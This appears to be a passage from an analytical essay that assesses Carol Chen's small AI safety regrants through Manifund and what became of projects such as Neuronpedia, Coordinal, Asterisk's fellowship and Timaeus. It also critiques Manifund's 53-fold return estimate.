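This gives a critic far more to check than Chen's comments on AI Digest or *Asterisk*. Even so, Kidd admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. So Chen's uncertainty about Neuronpedia wasn't only due to his being from outside the field.

Nanda and Chen both funded the *Asterisk* fellowship, so their reasoning can be compared more directly. Nanda, who gave $60,000, had discussed the plans with the magazine's editor, Clara Collier. He had run demanding online programmes himself and thought her methods for keeping the fellows on track were sensible. Several people he knew, and wanted to see write more, were keen to take part. He also considered adverse selection, the danger that a project still needs money because better-informed funders have turned it down, but concluded that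 this one had been overlooked.

Chen explained why the world needed more writers and why he admired *Asterisk*. Nanda also gave reasons to expect this particular course to work. Nanda was giving six times as much money, which justified more checking. When he gave less, he could be just as brief as Chen. He called his $5,000 for AI Digest a "token regrant" and said he would need to understand its finances before giving more.

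Chen's comments are often longer than Tristan Hume's explanation of his support for Apollo Research, but Chen rarely makes claims as specific about the research itself. In a few sentences published in Manifund's newsletter, Hume said that two of Apollo's founders had done work that contributed significantly to research at Anthropic on how models represent concepts. He also argued that Apollo could do its research outside a major AI company because it didn't need huge amounts of computing, and that a London office could hire talented people who would struggle to get American visas.

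None of these explanations includes an estimate of what each dollar would achieve. Chen's most quantitative reasoning is a separate attempt, with Marcus Abramovitch, to estimate the cost-effectiveness of people who make AI safety videos. Video suits this better than most of what he funds, because views and budgets are easy to count. The value of a view is much harder to estimate, because it depends on who watches and what they do afterwards. In his comment on Salaba's film, Chen compared audiences and noted the high price but didn't combine the two into an estimate.

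### Stated reasons and actual motives

Chen's comment on AI Digest when he made the grant was almost entirely positive. About a month later, Becker wrote on the same page that Chen was "a bit concerned" that other funders could easily consider the project and that Manifund had no particular advantage in funding it. Chen may have developed this concern only after making his grant. He had openly raised a similar point about the AI 2027 team, so he didn't generally hide such doubts. But people who read only his own comment on AI Digest would not have learned of this concern.

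He also had an incentive to be generous in these comments, because recipients and potential donors read them, and frankness about a project's weaknesses could make it harder for the project to raise money. The doubts he did publish, such as those about Neuronpedia and the film, are therefore more credible than his praise.

Chen may have made small grants partly to encourage other regrantors to give, though he didn't say so in the individual write-ups. In July 2023 he complained in Manifund's newsletter of "funder chicken", where each regrantor waits for someone else to pay first. A small public offer is one way to end the wait. A limited budget and many interests could also explain the small grants, and his comments don't show which reason mattered more.

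## What became of the grants

### Neuronpedia after the game

Johnny Lin's game collected more than 10,000 explanations from players, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's (Lin 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). But Lin decided that the game served only one part of one research question, and he closed it in early 2024.

Lin credits the new direction to Joseph Bloom, a researcher who worked with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The site gained about 295,000 pages, each on one feature from Bloom's autoencoders. Lin then rebuilt the site as a tool for researchers, who can now search for features, test them on new text and use them to change how a model behaves.

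By 9 February 2024 Lin had used up his grants and was paying for Neuronpedia himself. The Long-Term Future Fund then supported him for a year, and Manifund (2026) lists OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI safety fund AISTOF and SFF as later donors. The site now hosts Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names Neuronpedia as the host of an interactive display of the steps a model takes towards an answer. By 2026 Neuronpedia listed Anthropic as a supporter.

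Chen had reason to call the grant prescient, at least as a bet on Lin. It is much less clear whether the money helped. The grant paid for work Lin had already finished, so it could only affect what he did next. The other grant that Joel Becker had asked about came from "EV", presumably the charity Effective Ventures, and was worth $25,000, ten times Chen's $2,500. When Lin announced Neuronpedia's public release later in 2023, he mentioned his own money and a three-month grant from an EA fund, probably the EV grant, but not Manifund.

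Lin was grateful to Chen, and his final report thanks Manifund's team for "being our first donors", but he did not write that he would have stopped or gone more slowly without them. He would probably have carried on, since he told Becker in 2023 that he was more excited about the project than about anything he had ever worked on and wanted to do it full time for as long as possible.

When recruiting donors, Manifund makes the stronger claim that Neuronpedia "started as a $2500 Manifund proposal" and got the attention of regrantors. But Lin had a working demo before he applied, and his account on the site shows no grant besides Chen's.

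Another Manifund grant may have mattered more than Chen's $2,500. In July 2023 Marcus Abramovitch gave Bloom $25,000, which paid for six months of research, and Bloom later steered Lin towards the product that succeeded. Manifund presents the two grants as a single success, which is reasonable for the programme as a whole but gives Chen's grant some credit that belongs to Abramovitch's.

### Chen's other AI safety grantees

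Coordinal Research, which received $5,000 from Chen in April 2025, failed. Its founders had told Manifund that they would make their research tools fully available to safety researchers within three months. According to a post-mortem on the EA Forum by Ronak Mehta, one of the founders, an investor put in $125,000 the same month as Chen's grant. Mehta then parted with two co-founders, one after the other, while AI companies built features like his into their own products. In February 2026 he showed his app to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it.

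He did get one good result. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, his system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. But newer models soon matched it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) turned down his request for $1 million, and he wound the project down.

One of Mehta's lessons was that grants too small for the work "may be net-negative", because they keep a founder trying without enough money to succeed. He was writing mainly about the $125,000 and didn't blame his small donors, but the lesson applies to them too. A $5,000 grant is even further below what the work needed, though it is also less likely to persuade anyone to spend a year on a company.

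AI Digest has posted no progress update or final report on its Manifund page. Chen's $10,000 probably made little difference to the project. Open Philanthropy had given AI Digest $550,000 the year before, and its grant investigator was inclined to fund most or all of another year at the same size. Daniel Kokotajlo gave $100,000 directly. Becker, the project's biggest supporter among the regrantors, saw great scientific potential in the Agent Village but thought it "currently isn't doing a great job at science". He didn't know how far to trust the set-up, and the sample was tiny.

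The *Asterisk* fellowship went ahead. *AI Blogging Fellowship*, the call for applicants, offered 15 places, and *Asterisk AI Fellows*, Reletter's directory entry for the fellowship's newsletter, records more than 900 applications and a first cohort. The number of applications shows demand, but the fellowship aimed to produce people who keep writing, and the magazine has posted no report on Manifund about whether the fellows have done so.

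Asterisk's project would probably have gone ahead without Chen too. Neel Nanda told Manifund he was "excited to fully fund this", and he might well have paid the whole $70,000 budget if Chen had given nothing. In that case, Chen's main effect was to leave Nanda $10,000 for other projects. Asterisk also left the whole sum in its Manifund account for at least eight months, so it can't have needed the money urgently.

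Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) has the most encouraging early signs. Before Chen approved the project, it already had 194 registrations for its launch event and 43 applications from professionals considering a change of career, so his grant can't have produced those numbers. Since then, it has run a training programme and gained a second full-time worker. SAIGE measures its success by how many people move into AI safety work, but it has not reported that number on Manifund. Some of the recent praise on its page comes from its own executive adviser.

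For Salaba's film, there appears to be no public report on whether he finished the script, the test video or the production plan.

In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a review of his own 2023 regrants, Becker described Holly Elmore, now known for PauseAI US, as difficult to support with philanthropic funds. A small grant is more likely to matter to someone who is hard to fund. But Becker had been the first donor to nearly all his grantees, so Chen probably donated after him.

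### The successes of other regrantors

Manifund's best evidence comes from grants that Chen didn't make. In October 2023 Becker gave $7,200 to Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, so that Long could spend five weeks working instead of applying for jobs. Long, who called the grant "absolutely clutch", founded Eleos AI a year later. Eleos has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare.

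This is a better case than Neuronpedia, though the sums are similar. Becker paid for future work, and he prompted Long to ask for money.

Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 in January 2024 to a project that became the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. Researchers trying to remove such knowledge from AI models now use the benchmark as a standard test. Apollo Research has grown from eight people to about forty. Manifund finds Apollo less exciting because it had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

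### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Timaeus grew out of the Developmental Interpretability project, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg and two other regrantors gave it its first research funding, about $143,000, in 2023. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

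Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grants as if they were shares in a start-up. Chen seems to have been one of its authors, since a reader of Manifund's EA Forum version addressed them as "Austin and Carol". The calculation has four steps:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. To be cautious, Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million.
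3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000, multiplied by 53, is about $7.6 million. Manifund's whole regranting budget to date was $5.2 million.

Manifund said it assumed that all the donations in a year count as one funding round and that Timaeus "sold" the same share of its impact each year.

The result depends partly on money that isn't guaranteed. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the guaranteed money, the return is 36-fold and the stake is worth about $5.15 million, just short of the regranting budget.

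In a real company, early investors' share also shrinks each time the company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first donors would have kept about half their original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), cutting the return from 53-fold to about 27-fold. Timaeus's 20% share of the credit is also a guess. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute. If Timaeus deserves 5% of the credit, the return before dilution is 13-fold.

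The main problem, which better arithmetic wouldn't solve, is that the size of a grant reflects what a funder will spend on work that nobody has done yet, whereas the price of a company reflects the profits that investors expect. A project can attract a larger grant simply by being more expensive, and Resolution plans to use a lot of computing and pay salaries well above nonprofit norms. Grant size also depends on how much the funder has and wants to spend. Coefficient Giving made most of its largest grants for reducing global catastrophic risks in a single year, so the same team might have received much less two years earlier. Manifund's method would show a 53-fold return even if Resolution's research leads nowhere and the $160 million turns out to be a loss.

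Under this method, the 2023 donors also get credit for everything that followed. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that autumn. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, said that the regrants let the team start months earlier and that the public endorsements helped it raise money from SFF and others. A few months' head start for a good research group could easily be worth $143,000, which is a strong argument for the grant even without the $7.6 million.

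### Regrants that fitted poorly

Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, also chose three regrants, totalling $550,000, that seemed a poor fit for the programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might speed up AI development. Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a group that Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

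Chen commented on the review that he didn't think these were bad grants, but he wanted regrants to resemble early investments in undervalued people, and these looked to him more like late top-ups. He noticed that they were large, went to established organisations, and each came from a single, very busy regrantor.

Chen's own grants avoid most of these faults because they are so small. But he also wanted regranting to move money to projects that wouldn't otherwise get it, and his grants to AI Digest and the AI 2027 team look weak by that standard. Both were already well known and could expect far more money from other funders.

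Hendrycks objected to the review because he thought it was too early to judge his publishing grant. He suggested his WMDP grant as a better example, since it had similar characteristics and a longer record. A year later Manifund listed WMDP among its best regrants, so the features that worried Richardson don't reliably predict a poor result.

### Can one success pay for the rest?

Manifund published its list of successes while asking for donations. It had asked an AI system, Claude Cowork, to rank its past regrants, and took most of the list from the top of that ranking. The list includes none of Chen's grants from the 2025 cycle.

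Most of these grants are less than two years old, so their lack of results doesn't count for much yet. Seven months after Chen funded Neuronpedia, Lin had run out of grant money and was giving up Neuronpedia's game, and the grant would have looked like a disappointment then.

The lack of follow-up is harder to excuse. Chen has argued that many research nonprofits get less feedback from reality than companies, which have to earn revenue. Regular reports from grantees would provide some of that feedback. Becker went through his 2023 grants one by one and admitted that he had been "pretty wrong" about his main advantage as a grantmaker, his large professional network. Chen doesn't appear to have published a similar review of his own grants.

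Even a full list of the projects Chen turned down would help only if someone found out what became of them. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the Long-Term Future Fund approved 159 of 825 applications, but those figures don't show what happened to the other 666. If many of those projects were funded elsewhere and did equally well, the fund made less difference than its successes suggest.

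Manifund's answer to much of this is that giving is "hits-based", so a few successes can prove the programme's value. That reasoning holds if the failures do no serious harm, which Mehta's remark about small grants puts in some doubt, and if the grants are credited only with what they added to the successes. A project that would have succeeded without a grant can't make up for the failures.

For Chen alone, the argument depends almost entirely on Neuronpedia. His known AI safety grants total about $60,000. If a year of Neuronpedia is worth only the $250,000 that Lin wanted for running it, Chen's grant would have to bring the project forward by about three months to justify all the others (60,000 ÷ 250,000 = 0.24 years). If a year is worth ten times that, nine days would be enough.

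Nine days is a low threshold, and a tool that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use could well be worth that much. But at the rates Chen assumed for such engineering, $2,500 would pay for a week at most. Anything more the grant contributed must have come from encouragement or publicity, and Lin has never said how much those mattered.
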